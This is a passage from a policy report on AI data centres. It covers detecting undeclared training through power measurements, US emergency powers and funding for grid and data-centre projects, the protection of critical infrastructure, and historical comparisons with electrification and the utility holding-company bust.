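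An external probe avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single chip. They could recognise training mainly because the chip briefly draws less power each time it updates the model. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small updates into ordinary inference. Disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

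Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that an operator had declared, then looked for anything unlike it. The method caught hidden training in a median of three seconds, but it failed if the operator secretly trained a model during the original recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings made the detector miss one form of hidden training, without setting off any alarm. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips run during the recording.

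A single meter for the whole site would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a pattern in power use that repeats about once a second during a large training run. Operators could disrupt this pattern by varying the amount of work between updates, but they would then need 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model.

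| Study | Sensor | Undisguised work | Disguised training | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings | 98.2% correct | 43–87% correct in the hardest cases | Operator could fake readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% correct | 48–88% caught in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 episodes caught | Operator could corrupt the recording |
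| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power meter | At least 96% of training caught, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% caught within a day | Simulated data |

False alarms add up quickly. A 1% rate for each five-minute period would produce about three a day at an honest site. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence over time and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If inspectors restarted that test every day at 100 honest sites, they could still expect:

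100 sites × 365 days × 0.1% = about 37 false alarms a year

Inspectors could check 37 alarms, but a government that responded to each one with sabotage would soon attack an innocent site. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also be mistaken for training.

Power meters are a poor way to measure how much computing has taken place, because the energy needed for a calculation varies with the precision of the numbers and other settings. If a declared job could plausibly use anything from 100 to 130 MWh, an operator could run it on 100 MWh and use the other 30 for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. They found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity, and that power readings alone could not rule out 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden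 work may use a faster, less precise number format than the declared work.

Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the limit to 5.9% in the best case. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would still allow the work of about 5,900 chips.

### Can a protected site also be open to inspection?

Burying a data centre, as the UAE is considering, hides the building from satellites, but the site still needs power lines and must release heat. A state could also divide a 1 GW campus into ten 100 MW sites, but all ten would still be well above the size that satellites can reliably find. To get below 10 MW each, the state would need more than 100 sites, which inspectors would struggle to monitor and the owner would struggle to connect and defend.

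Batteries conflict with monitoring because they smooth out the power swings that a site meter is meant to detect. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, electrical equipment that removed nearly all of the signal at the wrong frequency roughly halved the detection rate. Inspectors could probably avoid this by putting their meter between the batteries and the chips, but they would then need access inside the site.

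That access creates security risks. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover AI models' designs and even the text that users typed. A company might reasonably fear that a foreign inspector's probe would help a rival copy its model. A site meter that takes a few readings a second should reveal much less than a probe that takes millions, so both sides may find it easier to accept, even if it misses more.

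MAIM depends on rivals being able to destroy a data centre, while verification only requires that inspectors know where it is and have access to it. A state could surround a declared site with concrete and air defences and still let inspectors read a meter. Under MAIM, the same defences would look to rivals like preparation for a bid for dominance. States that want both security and restraint would do better to protect their sites openly than to leave them exposed, although their rivals would then have fewer ways to stop a violation that inspectors found.

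## How are governments planning for power and data centres in a crisis or war?

Governments have done more to increase the supply of electricity than to decide who would get it in a shortage. The United States is using a Korean War-era law, federal land and military bases to add power plants and data centres. Several other countries have clearer rules on protecting data centres, but even a site classed as critical may not get priority for electricity.

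### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that American industry could supply the armed forces in the Korean War. Title I of the act lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers', and Title III lets it pay companies to increase production. Before using Title III, the president must find that a product is essential to national defence and that industry will not supply it in time without help, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* explains.

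President Trump made five such findings on 20 April 2026, covering the grid, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and oil. The grid finding, the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), describes American capacity to produce transformers and other large equipment as "dangerously limited". It authorises the energy secretary to buy equipment, promise to buy it later or help finance factories. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) gives similar powers for "large-scale" energy projects and covers early costs such as engineering, land and permits. Neither mentions data centres, although both could help supply them. Both waive the act's usual conditions, such as notifying Congress of larger projects, because of the energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025.

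These findings provide no funding, but Congress had set aside $1 billion for the act in July 2025 without naming any projects. The plans below, announced by late October 2026, total up to $892 million. The figures come from Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026) and *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

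| Project | Maximum funding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million | 48% |
| Oil refineries | $150 million | 17% |
| Second power line to central Alaska | $150 million | 17% |
| Coal export terminal, California | $75 million | 8% |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million | 6% |
| Gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million | 5% |

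Coal would get 56% of the money and the grid 22%. None of the six projects is a transformer factory, although the grid finding lists transformers first among essential equipment.

The Alaska line has the clearest defence purpose, because it will give the state's main towns and military bases a second route for power if the existing one fails. The Virginia project will fit existing lines with better wires and sensors so they can carry another 290 MW, less than a third of what a 1 GW data centre campus can draw. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) gives a 48-month schedule for the work, though Roll Call reported two years.

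Other programmes also fund the grid. In September the Department of Energy announced $1.9 billion for transmission projects that it expects to add 23 GW of grid capacity, as Howland reports in *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding* (2026). In October it offered more than $230 million to expand American manufacturing of grid equipment, according to *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid* (2026). Better lines help only if power plants elsewhere have electricity to spare.

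Title I costs the government much less, because it changes which customers suppliers serve first. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order from August, sets out the procedure. Officials can give a contract a "DO" rating or, for the most urgent programmes, a "DX" rating. Suppliers must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before unrated ones, even if this delays other customers' goods. The department can also ask to control how a product is distributed across the whole market, but it treats this as an extraordinary step that must involve its senior leaders.

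A rating could get a replacement transformer to a damaged substation months earlier, but it does not increase the number of transformers made. If a factory makes 100 a year and the government claims 20, other buyers have to share the remaining 80.

### Federal land and military bases

The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an order Trump signed in July, directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews for AI data centres that need more than 100 MW of new load, and for the power plants, lines and chip factories that serve them. It also presumes that a federal grant or loan covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself require a federal environmental review.

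The same order directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer land for data centres, and the Pentagon to lease sites on its bases. The Department of Energy had already asked companies for ideas that April, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Paducah, where uranium enrichment had once needed large power connections.

The US Army has gone furthest in offering land on its bases for data centres. In March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop a site at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data-centre company CyrusOne to develop one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Each project would cost about $2 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, which cites the Financial Times. The developers would pay for everything, including eventual removal, and the Army would receive computing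 in return for the land. The Fort Bliss data centre is due to open in the 2027 fiscal year and the Dugway one in 2029.

The Army secretary called Fort Bliss the Pentagon's first hyperscale data centre. If the $2 billion includes the computers, the IEA's cost estimate implies a fairly small one:

$2 billion ÷ $40,000–50,000 per kW = 40–50 MW

The site could be much larger if customers bring their own chips.

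An Army request for ideas on data centres, manufacturing and other projects drew 200 proposals (Myers, *The Army wants to build a better data center*, 2026). In November the Army offered 25-year leases at nine bases, with bids due by 18 January 2027 (Cook, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, 2026). It will consider a power plant, with or without a data centre, but not a data centre alone. In return for the leases, the Army wants a more resilient energy supply for its bases (Federal News Network, *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers*, 2026).

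Developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. Suppose a base uses 30 MW:

30 MW × 24 hours × 14 days = about 10,000 MWh

Diesel generators would burn about 2.5 million litres of fuel to produce that much electricity. A 1 GW gas plant built for a data centre could supply the base with 3% of its output, if its pipeline kept working. The base therefore gets a cheap reserve, while the data centre gets land and perhaps easier permitting.

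Small nuclear reactors could power military bases without a pipeline. An executive order of May 2025 required the Army to have one running on a domestic base by 30 September 2028, and that November the Army named nine bases for its Janus reactor programme. Three of them are also on the new list for data centres. Each reactor would produce at most about 20 MW, which is enough for many bases but only a fiftieth of what a 1 GW data centre campus can draw.

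### What critical status changes

Governments differ more in what they do with the term "critical infrastructure" than in whether they apply it to data centres.

| Place | Which data centres | What operators must do | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | All, since September 2024 | Nothing because of the designation alone | Monitor threats, advise, coordinate the response |
| European Union | Most medium and large commercial providers | Manage security risks, give warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | Inspect and fine |
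| Australia | Those that store or process important data for government or other critical sectors | Manage risks, report the worst cyber incidents within 12 hours | Give orders, and intervene as a last resort |
| China | Those that regulators select | Vet key staff, test security every year, submit some purchases for review | Order power and telecoms companies to give them special support |
| United States | No separate category | Depends on the customers and the state | Depends on the agency |

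Britain's designation gave data centres a dedicated team of officials and better access to the security agencies. Because it did not impose legal duties, it could take effect in a day. The duties needed an act of Parliament and are in a separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced in November 2025, the bill covered data centres of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if a company runs the site only for itself.

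EU law puts more weight on computer security than on physical defence. The directive on the resilience of critical entities covers threats such as sabotage and natural disasters, but exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties. A companion directive, NIS2, covers data centres and requires them to protect their systems against both physical and digital threats. Fines for the largest providers can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Australia's government has stronger emergency powers. For example, its signals intelligence agency can step in during a serious cyberattack if the operator cannot or will not respond.

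China comes closest to linking the protection of critical computer systems with electricity supply. Its 2021 regulations require energy and telecoms companies to give special support to such systems in other industries. The authorities do not publish a full list of these systems, so outsiders cannot tell how many data centres would benefit.

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead federal agency. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes making AI data centres the 17th, because they now fall under several sectors and no agency would lead the response to an attack. It also notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

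A 17th sector would give companies one agency to call, which would help in the first hours of an attack. It might not do much more without new legislation, because a president can name a lead agency but cannot give it powers that Congress has not granted. Deciding which data centres to include would also be difficult, since a hospital's records may be stored in an ordinary cloud building while an AI data centre is used to generate videos. Designating data centres by the services they support would protect the hospital better than designating them by the type of chip they use.

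Existing cooperation depends on temporary laws. Companies that share information about cyber threats have legal protection only until 11 December 2026, and banks and utilities want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

### Who pays for guards and air defence

Owners normally pay for guards, fences, stronger walls and backup systems, and recover the cost from customers. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs at least $2 billion more in cyber and physical defences for AI data centres by 2030. That is about 0.3% of what the leading hyperscalers and AI computing companies planned to invest in 2026, so the industry can afford it. But owners have little reason to spend more on security than they need to protect their own income.

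American companies generally may not jam or shoot down drones, so they can buy sensors and concrete protection but have to rely on public authorities to stop an attack. Ukraine has used public and donor money to build concrete shelters around important transformers, since a power company cannot reasonably fund wartime protection from its customers' bills. A hyperscaler could likewise argue that the public should pay for protection against attacks provoked by its government's foreign policy. But interceptors are scarce, and an air-defence battery that guards a data centre cannot also guard an airfield or a city's power station.

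Responsibility for protecting data centres is least clear abroad. The American Security Project points out that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American data centres in other countries. A host country that expects American air defence should therefore get a written commitment before construction begins.

### War production on a crowded grid

In March 2026 CSIS published the most detailed public estimate of the energy American arms production would need in a major war. *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base* compares current production with a peacetime build-up and with full mobilisation for a war of about five years in the Indo-Pacific. The researchers broke each weapon down into materials such as aluminium, titanium and electronics. They multiplied the weight of each material by the energy needed to make it, and then by the number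 of weapons.

The war scenario needs 17.4 petajoules a year, five times the baseline. In the units used for power plants, that is:

17.4 petajoules ÷ 3.6 = 4.8 TWh a year, or about 550 MW on average

A single 1 GW data centre campus can use more energy than the 550 MW total. That total includes gas and coal burned in furnaces, so the electricity alone would be less. Aluminium accounts for 7,068 terajoules. At CSIS's figure of 155 megajoules per kilogram, that is enough for about 46,000 tonnes of metal, little more than a tenth of what the government called for in 1941.

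CSIS thinks its estimate is too low, because it includes only some weapons and leaves out the energy for assembling them. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would equal about a ninth of the 48.5 GW of data centres that developers plan in the PJM region. The American Gas Foundation supported the study, and some of the study's recommendations would speed up gas projects. But the conclusion that the country has enough energy in total is more credible because it does not help a sponsor who wants to sell more gas.

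The problem is therefore getting power to particular factories. The PJM region has 55% of American production capacity for titanium, 50% for aluminium, 31% for steel and 12% for semiconductors. About 73% of titanium capacity is in counties with a poor record on power cuts. In early 2026 PJM's interim chief executive said much new generating capacity was unlikely before 2032.

Factories have already shut down because power was too expensive or unavailable. A large aluminium smelter in Kentucky shut down in 2022 when its electricity costs tripled. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, officials asked Samsung, NXP and Infineon to close their chip factories so that homes could have the electricity. The companies lost weeks of production and scrapped wafers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Closing the factories was probably right, since people were freezing, but it shows that a factory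 can lose power even when its products are strategically important.

### Who can order a power cut

A grid operator can order immediate power cuts in an emergency that could cause a wider blackout. PJM tells each utility how many megawatts to drop, and the utility chooses the circuits, usually sparing those that serve hospitals and other essential users. A 2025 Texas law requires most new customers of 75 MW or more to accept disconnection in such an emergency. PJM has also proposed cutting power to new customers when demand is high, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Nation’s Largest Grid Operator Warns Drastic Measures Required*.

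The US energy secretary can order power plants to keep running during a shortage. In January 2026, the Department of Energy also used this power to let grid operators in Texas and the PJM region tell data centres to switch to their backup generators during a winter storm. This freed up grid capacity while the data centres could keep running, but only until their diesel ran out.

After an attack on the grid, the president can declare a grid security emergency. The energy secretary may then order utilities to protect or restore important parts of the grid, for up to 15 days at a time. The law singles out "defense critical electric infrastructure", equipment that serves a vital defence site but belongs to someone else. CSIS reports that officials apply this label almost exclusively to military bases, and wants them to extend it to titanium plants, smelters and chip factories. The May 2025 order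 on reactors directed the Department of Energy to start giving comparable status to AI data centres at its own sites. Some data centres could therefore get priority before the factories that make metal for aircraft.

Other governments also decide who gets power in an emergency separately from which sites count as critical. Britain's code for planned power cuts exempts some sites that need a continuous supply, but a data centre qualifies only if it meets the code's own conditions. In August 2022, when drought reduced hydroelectric output in China's Sichuan province, officials ordered factories in most of its cities to close for days to keep households supplied.

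### Which computing should stay on

None of these powers comes with a public ranking of computing tasks by priority. A sensible ranking would depend on how much harm a power cut to each task would cause and how quickly the task could resume. The order below is one possible ranking for a shortage lasting a few hours.

| Use of power | Effect of a cut lasting several hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|
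| Emergency calls, hospital systems, grid control | People may die | Keep on |
| Military command and intelligence | Commanders may lose information in a crisis | Keep on |
| Aluminium smelter | Molten metal can solidify, and restarting may take months | Keep on, with short reductions |
| Chip factory | Unfinished wafers may be lost | Cut only with warning |
| Ordinary AI services | Users wait or lose the service | Reduce |
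| AI training | The job resumes from a saved copy | Cut first |

If a 1 GW campus used half its power for training, pausing that training would free 500 MW, close to the average power needed in CSIS's whole war scenario. Many data centre services cannot easily cut their demand, but CSIS is too pessimistic about training when it says that data centres, like factories, have little ability to do so.

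A long war would change the ranking. Pausing AI training for a few hours does a developer little harm, but pausing it for months could lose a country its lead in AI models, which Deptula and others think could decide a war. Ministers would then have to choose between better models later and more weapons now, and they should not leave that choice to grid engineers during an emergency.

A utility also cannot tell from its meters which servers are training a model and which are running a hospital's records. Data centres would have to agree beforehand how many megawatts they can drop and how fast, then decide for themselves which work to stop. Regular tests would discourage them from promising reductions they cannot deliver. The tests should also check that sites reduce their load gradually, to avoid a repeat of the Virginia events.

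### Copies, spares and drills

In 2017, long before the strikes in the Gulf, Estonia made an agreement with Luxembourg to store copies of important state databases there, in a "data embassy" with legal protections similar to those of a diplomatic mission.

Spare computing capacity is expensive. A report from the American Security Project recommends fully duplicated systems, including power, cooling and AI hardware, for the most reliable service. Duplicating a 1 GW campus would cost about another $45 billion, so this makes sense only for a small set of essential services. The report also recommends building more data centres to provide spare capacity, but in a boom companies will rent that capacity out unless someone pays them to keep it idle. A government could instead pay for the right to displace ordinary customers in an emergency, as utilities pay factories to accept power interruptions.

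Spare transformers are better value, because a large one costs millions of dollars while an idle 1 GW site loses about $750 million of its value a month. American utilities have a programme for sharing spares after a terrorist attack, but it does not cover a data centre's own equipment. Hyperscalers could set up a similar pool if they used the same transformer designs, and they would need to store the spares away from the sites that would use them.

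Drills can reveal when two backup plans depend on the same thing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that utilities increasingly need AI to manage the grid, while AI needs the grid for power. If a utility's restoration plan relies on an AI model in a data centre that has no electricity, its staff need to know how to work without the model. The Pentagon already runs energy exercises at its bases, some of which cut a base off from the grid to see what fails. CSIS wants joint exercises with energy officials and grid operators to include defence factories. Adding cloud companies would show whether the promised load reductions and backups work at the same time.

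### Security as a reason and as a pretext

The argument for giving some data centres priority is that losing power there would harm other people. If a site runs hospital systems or military communications, its customers lose far more in a blackout than the owner loses in revenue. Power lines and transformers also take too long to obtain after a war has started. The America First Policy Institute says that progress in AI may soon depend on how quickly the United States can build energy infrastructure. That is a good reason to build early, but it does not justify federal help or protection from power cuts for every AI data centre.

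Critics think the government uses "national defense" to justify projects it wants for other reasons. The Cato Institute's Colin Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have defined national defense ever more widely and used the act to subsidise favoured industries. The energy awards give that criticism some support. Roll Call found that officials announced several of them alongside Republican candidates shortly before the November elections. The coal export terminal is especially hard to justify as a way to supply American bases or factories. The gas pipeline is easier to justify because it would bring fuel to a region that needs it, though New York officials have opposed it.

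Projects on military land raise a similar objection, because local zoning rules often have less force there. In an August 2026 poll that Cook cites, about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. Shortly before the Army offered its nine sites, a veterans' group had called for a pause on building data centres on public land. The Army can reasonably answer that its bases need reliable power. That argument is strong for a plant that keeps a base running for 14 days, but weaker for a data centre that uses most of the plant's output to serve commercial customers.

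Giving a project federal priority can also burden others without any visible subsidy, since other buyers may have to wait for equipment or local customers may have to pay for a new power line. Officials could make these choices easier to judge by stating which defence or emergency service each project supports, how long that service could run without it, and who will pay if the expected demand does not arrive.

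A detailed list of vital sites and their power supplies would help an attacker, so governments could not publish all of it. CSIS notes that American law already exempts such information from public disclosure but allows federal agencies to share it with state authorities under confidentiality agreements. State regulators could therefore check a claim that a project serves national security before asking households to pay for it.

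## How well does the comparison with twentieth-century power plants hold?

Much of the case for treating data centres as a national concern rests on an analogy with electricity. CSIS argues that electricity was a general-purpose input to economic growth in the twentieth century, and that computing is becoming "a foundational input to innovation in the twenty-first century". On this view, a country short of computing would fall behind in nearly every industry at once, as a country short of electricity did.

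The best historical support for the analogy comes from military history. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) class electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread to many uses and bring benefits mainly through changes in other technologies. They argue that armed forces can exploit such a technology only if a strong civilian industry supports them.

The evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia around the First World War. The Russian military sponsored electrical research and trained scientists, but Russian industry bought its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad and could not make them when the war cut off imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany took 100,000 Russian prisoners, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. Russia's submarines were much closer to British standards, which suggests that a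 generally weak economy was not the only reason its electrical equipment lagged.

This is only one case, and the submarines depended on German engines. The case also supports a narrower claim than CSIS makes. Russia lacked companies and engineers who could make and use electrical equipment, and building more power stations would not have fixed that shortage.

### The data centre beside the power plant

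CSIS compares computing with electricity. Comparing the buildings that produce them is a harder test.

| Feature | Power plant | Data centre | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of use | Almost every home and business | Many businesses and public services, with AI still spreading | Increasingly |
| Storage | Fuel and reservoirs keep, but electricity mostly does not | Data and trained models keep, but unused computing time does not | Largely |
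| Transport of output | Power lines, with losses over distance | Fibre-optic cable, across oceans | No |
| Working life | 30–40 years, and longer for dams | 3–5 years for chips, decades for the building | No |
| Ownership | Public bodies and regulated utilities | Mostly a few private companies | Only with the 1920s |
| Time to replace | 4–7 years' wait for a gas turbine | About 2 years in the United States, if power and chips are available | Partly |
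| Dependence on imports | Fuel in some countries, and large transformers | Chips almost everywhere | Data centres are more dependent |

*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that Americans had adopted electricity more broadly than information technology. The gap is probably narrower now, because AI has since given people many more reasons to use computers. Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than ownership in the electricity industry has been for most of its history. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's total, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

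The difference in transport matters most for deciding where to build. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, put the energy needed to send data at about 0.06 kWh per gigabyte. Suppose a text answer and everything sent with it come to 100 kilobytes:

0.0001 GB × 0.06 kWh = 0.006 watt-hours

Sending an answer from a data centre adds less than 1% to the energy used to produce it, based on the IEA's generous figure of 1 watt-hour for production. A country can therefore use computing from another continent, which it could not do with electricity.

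Qu and colleagues modelled what would happen if developers put new data centres where energy, water, land and fibre were most favourable. More than 95% of the capacity that would otherwise be waiting for a grid connection in 2030 could open, and construction would cost 44–47% less. The best locations in the model were Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. But the model accounts for risk only through financing costs, so it reflects the risk of war only to the extent that lenders have priced it in. Iranian drones have already closed data centres on the Arabian Peninsula.

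China is trying something similar within its own borders. Its plan to move computing west, which the Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America's hidden arms race with China* dates to 2022, offers much of the benefit of moving computing to cheap power without the risk that a foreign government will cut it off.

A data centre is also a customer of power plants, so its counterpart in the wartime power system was the smelter or the enrichment plant rather than the dam. When the Tennessee Valley Authority finished a dam in 1942, the region's smelters had more electricity to draw on. A new data centre leaves other users with less unless its owner also adds supply. The dependence is mostly one-way. Power stations could keep running after most data centres had failed, at least for as long as utilities can manage the grid without cloud software, but a data centre that loses its supply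 can run only on its batteries and stored fuel.

### Why factories waited forty years

Electricity took a long time to make factories more productive. Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". He defended his argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), where he used the history of the dynamo, or electrical generator, to ask why computers had done so little for productivity.

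How well the comparison holds depends partly on how factories distributed power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and how a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

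The first factories to electrify kept nearly all of the steam mill's layout. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Factories later divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But they had to redesign the factory first, and an owner with a working steam mill had little reason to hurry.

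Devine's figures show that the gains came late. Output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose by 12% from 1909 to 1919 and by 72% from 1919 to 1929. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50% in the next ten years. Factories were also mechanising the handling of materials in the 1920s, so electricity does not account for all of the gains. But David found that the spread of unit drive was strongly associated with the surge in productivity.

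### Is AI on the same path?

Many organisations now use AI much as the Taftville mill used its motors. They give employees a chatbot but leave the surrounding procedures, records and approvals unchanged. The energy companies that told the IEA they lacked digital skills and had fragmented data were working with the equivalent of an old factory layout. The Pentagon's Maven system looks more like unit drive, because much of its gain came from joining up data and reorganising the work around it.

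There are good reasons to expect a shorter wait than there was with electricity. To use electric power, a mill needed motors, wiring and often a new building, whereas an office can rent AI over its existing internet connection. AI can also do some of the reorganising, such as rewriting old software or cleaning up records, which electric motors could not do. And AI is getting cheaper to run far faster than electricity did. The real price of electric power fell by 10% a year at its fastest, between 1912 and 1920, while the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least 90% a year.

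The economist Jack Triplett had already raised the point about price in relation to computers. David replied that the pace depended on how easily people could change everything around the new technology, which a cheaper input did not determine. His reply is strong for hospitals, ministries and armies, which change their procedures slowly whatever the software costs, but weaker for a new company that has no old procedures to change.

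David also warned against using his analogy to make forecasts. He noticed that factory motors and computers spread at almost the same rate, about 26% a year, but thought such matches were probably coincidences. Ding and Dafoe, by contrast, reasoned that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they noted some evidence that such delays have shortened. The use of Maven against Iran in 2026 makes the 2050s look too late for a first major effect. It is weaker evidence of when AI will have spread through the rest of an army, such as its supply depots and repair workshops.

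If even a shortened version of David's argument is right, some countries will probably own more computing than their organisations know how to use. Training engineers and reorganising public services might then do more for national strength than building another data-centre campus. Companies may also be building too much, too early.

### When the builders go bankrupt

Electricity had its own investment boom. Shackell (2025) cites an estimate that utilities made up 18% of the value of the New York Stock Exchange by September 1929. Many belonged to holding companies, which produced no power but owned shares in utilities, often through several layers of borrowing.

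Suppose a power company has assets worth $100 million and owes lenders $50 million. A holding company buys all its shares for $50 million, borrowing half the price. A second holding company buys all the first one's shares for $25 million, again borrowing half. The second holding company's owners now control the power company with $12.5 million of their own money. If the power company's assets lose 12.5% of their value, these owners lose their entire investment, even if all the generators still work.

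After the crash, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into bankruptcy or receivership, and 23 more defaulted on interest payments, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. The Federal Trade Commission had already called the holding company structure "frequently a menace to the investor or the consumer or both" in 1928, according to EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*. Congress passed the 1935 act to let regulators reorganise the industry.

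Demand for electricity persisted after the holding companies failed. According to census figures, Americans used nearly four times as much electricity in 1939 as in 1917. Investors in the companies were right that demand would grow but still lost their money, which Krugman (2025) sees as a warning about AI.

Some of today's data-centre financing supports the comparison. Bloomberg's *AI Data Center Boom Sparks Fears of Glut Amid Lending Frenzy* (2025) reported that one borrower had sought a loan for 150% of a project's construction cost, and that some companies were keeping debts off their balance sheets. Fund managers quoted by S&P Global (2025) worried about "circular funding", in which suppliers invest in their own customers. However, the largest builders are profitable companies that have paid for most of their data centres with their own cash, so they could survive losses that would have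 ruined a 1920s holding company. Demand also looks real, because AI providers' revenue is rising and memory chips are in short supply.

If a bust did come, however, it would leave less behind than the one in 1929. Computers account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Analysts give most AI processors a useful life of three to five years, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) draws a comparison with telecommunications, where companies laid far too much optical fibre around 2000, and concludes that the fibre was eventually useful but that the financing and timing were often wrong. Fibre can still be used after ten years without customers, but AI chips left idle that long would be obsolete.

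The power plants would last, but they could outlast the demand they were built to meet. Electrical Contractor's *Galloping Growth or Dot-Com Deja Vu?* describes utilities making 30- to 40-year investments to serve a market that changes by the day. Such a plant would outlast six to thirteen generations of chips. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on a plant for a data centre, spreads the cost evenly over 40 years, and loses that customer after ten. The utility's other customers would have to pay the remaining $1.5 billion, unless someone else wants the power. The IEA adds that data centre operators often request larger grid connections than they need at first and install servers gradually, so even a successful site can leave equipment idle for years.

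### Smelters, arms factories, oil and telephones

Other analogies fit parts of the subject better, and each one points to a different policy.

| Analogy | What it explains best | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelters | The physical site and its demand for power | Build where power is plentiful and ship the output |
| Arms factories | Sites that do military or classified work | Guaranteed contracts, priority orders, protection |
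| Oil | The supply of AI chips | Several suppliers, reserves, export controls |
| Telecommunications networks | Cloud services that many users share | Duplicate routes, reliability rules, a duty to serve |

The aluminium smelter is the closest physical match to a data centre, since it turns a large, concentrated supply of electricity into something easy to ship. But smelter operators look for cheap power, while AI developers look for power they can get soon. A country can stockpile aluminium before a war, and it can store trained models in the same way, but it can't store the computing time needed to run them.

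The arms-factory analogy appeals to people who want the public to accept data centres. Fortune (2026) quotes Deptula's claim that data is no longer "merely a tool of commerce", and the Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* calls data centres "the factories of the digital age". CSIS, which also wants more data centres built, concedes that they employ far fewer people than factories and buy less from local suppliers. Data centres also do mostly civilian work. If arms-factory rules applied to the whole industry, a video generator would have the same claim on scarce transformers as a system that tracks missiles.

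Stockpiling chips the way countries stockpile oil would work badly. Oil is as good after five years in a tank as after one, but a chip with a useful life of three to five years loses between a fifth and a third of its value each year, even if nobody uses it. A government worried about an embargo would do better to secure several suppliers or pay for emergency access to companies' chips.

The telecommunications analogy suits ordinary cloud services, whose customers mainly need reliability. Another Washington Examiner article, *America is having the wrong data center conversation*, goes further and calls digital infrastructure a "fifth utility". If governments took that literally, they would regulate prices and require operators to serve everyone, as they do with electricity, which might make the comparison less appealing to the companies that favour it.

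### What planners can borrow

The most useful lesson from the power plants is the value of starting early. The Tennessee Valley Authority could expand quickly in 1940 because it had already spent years building dams. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* reports that waits for gas turbines are now four to seven years, so a government that begins building after a crisis starts will probably be too late.

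The power contract for the Portsmouth enrichment plant is also worth copying, because it protected the utilities in case their customer's plans changed. Regulators could likewise require data-centre developers to guarantee their payments with bonds or insurance. An insurer would have to price the risk of a developer defaulting, and that price would be a better guide for the public than the developer's own forecast.

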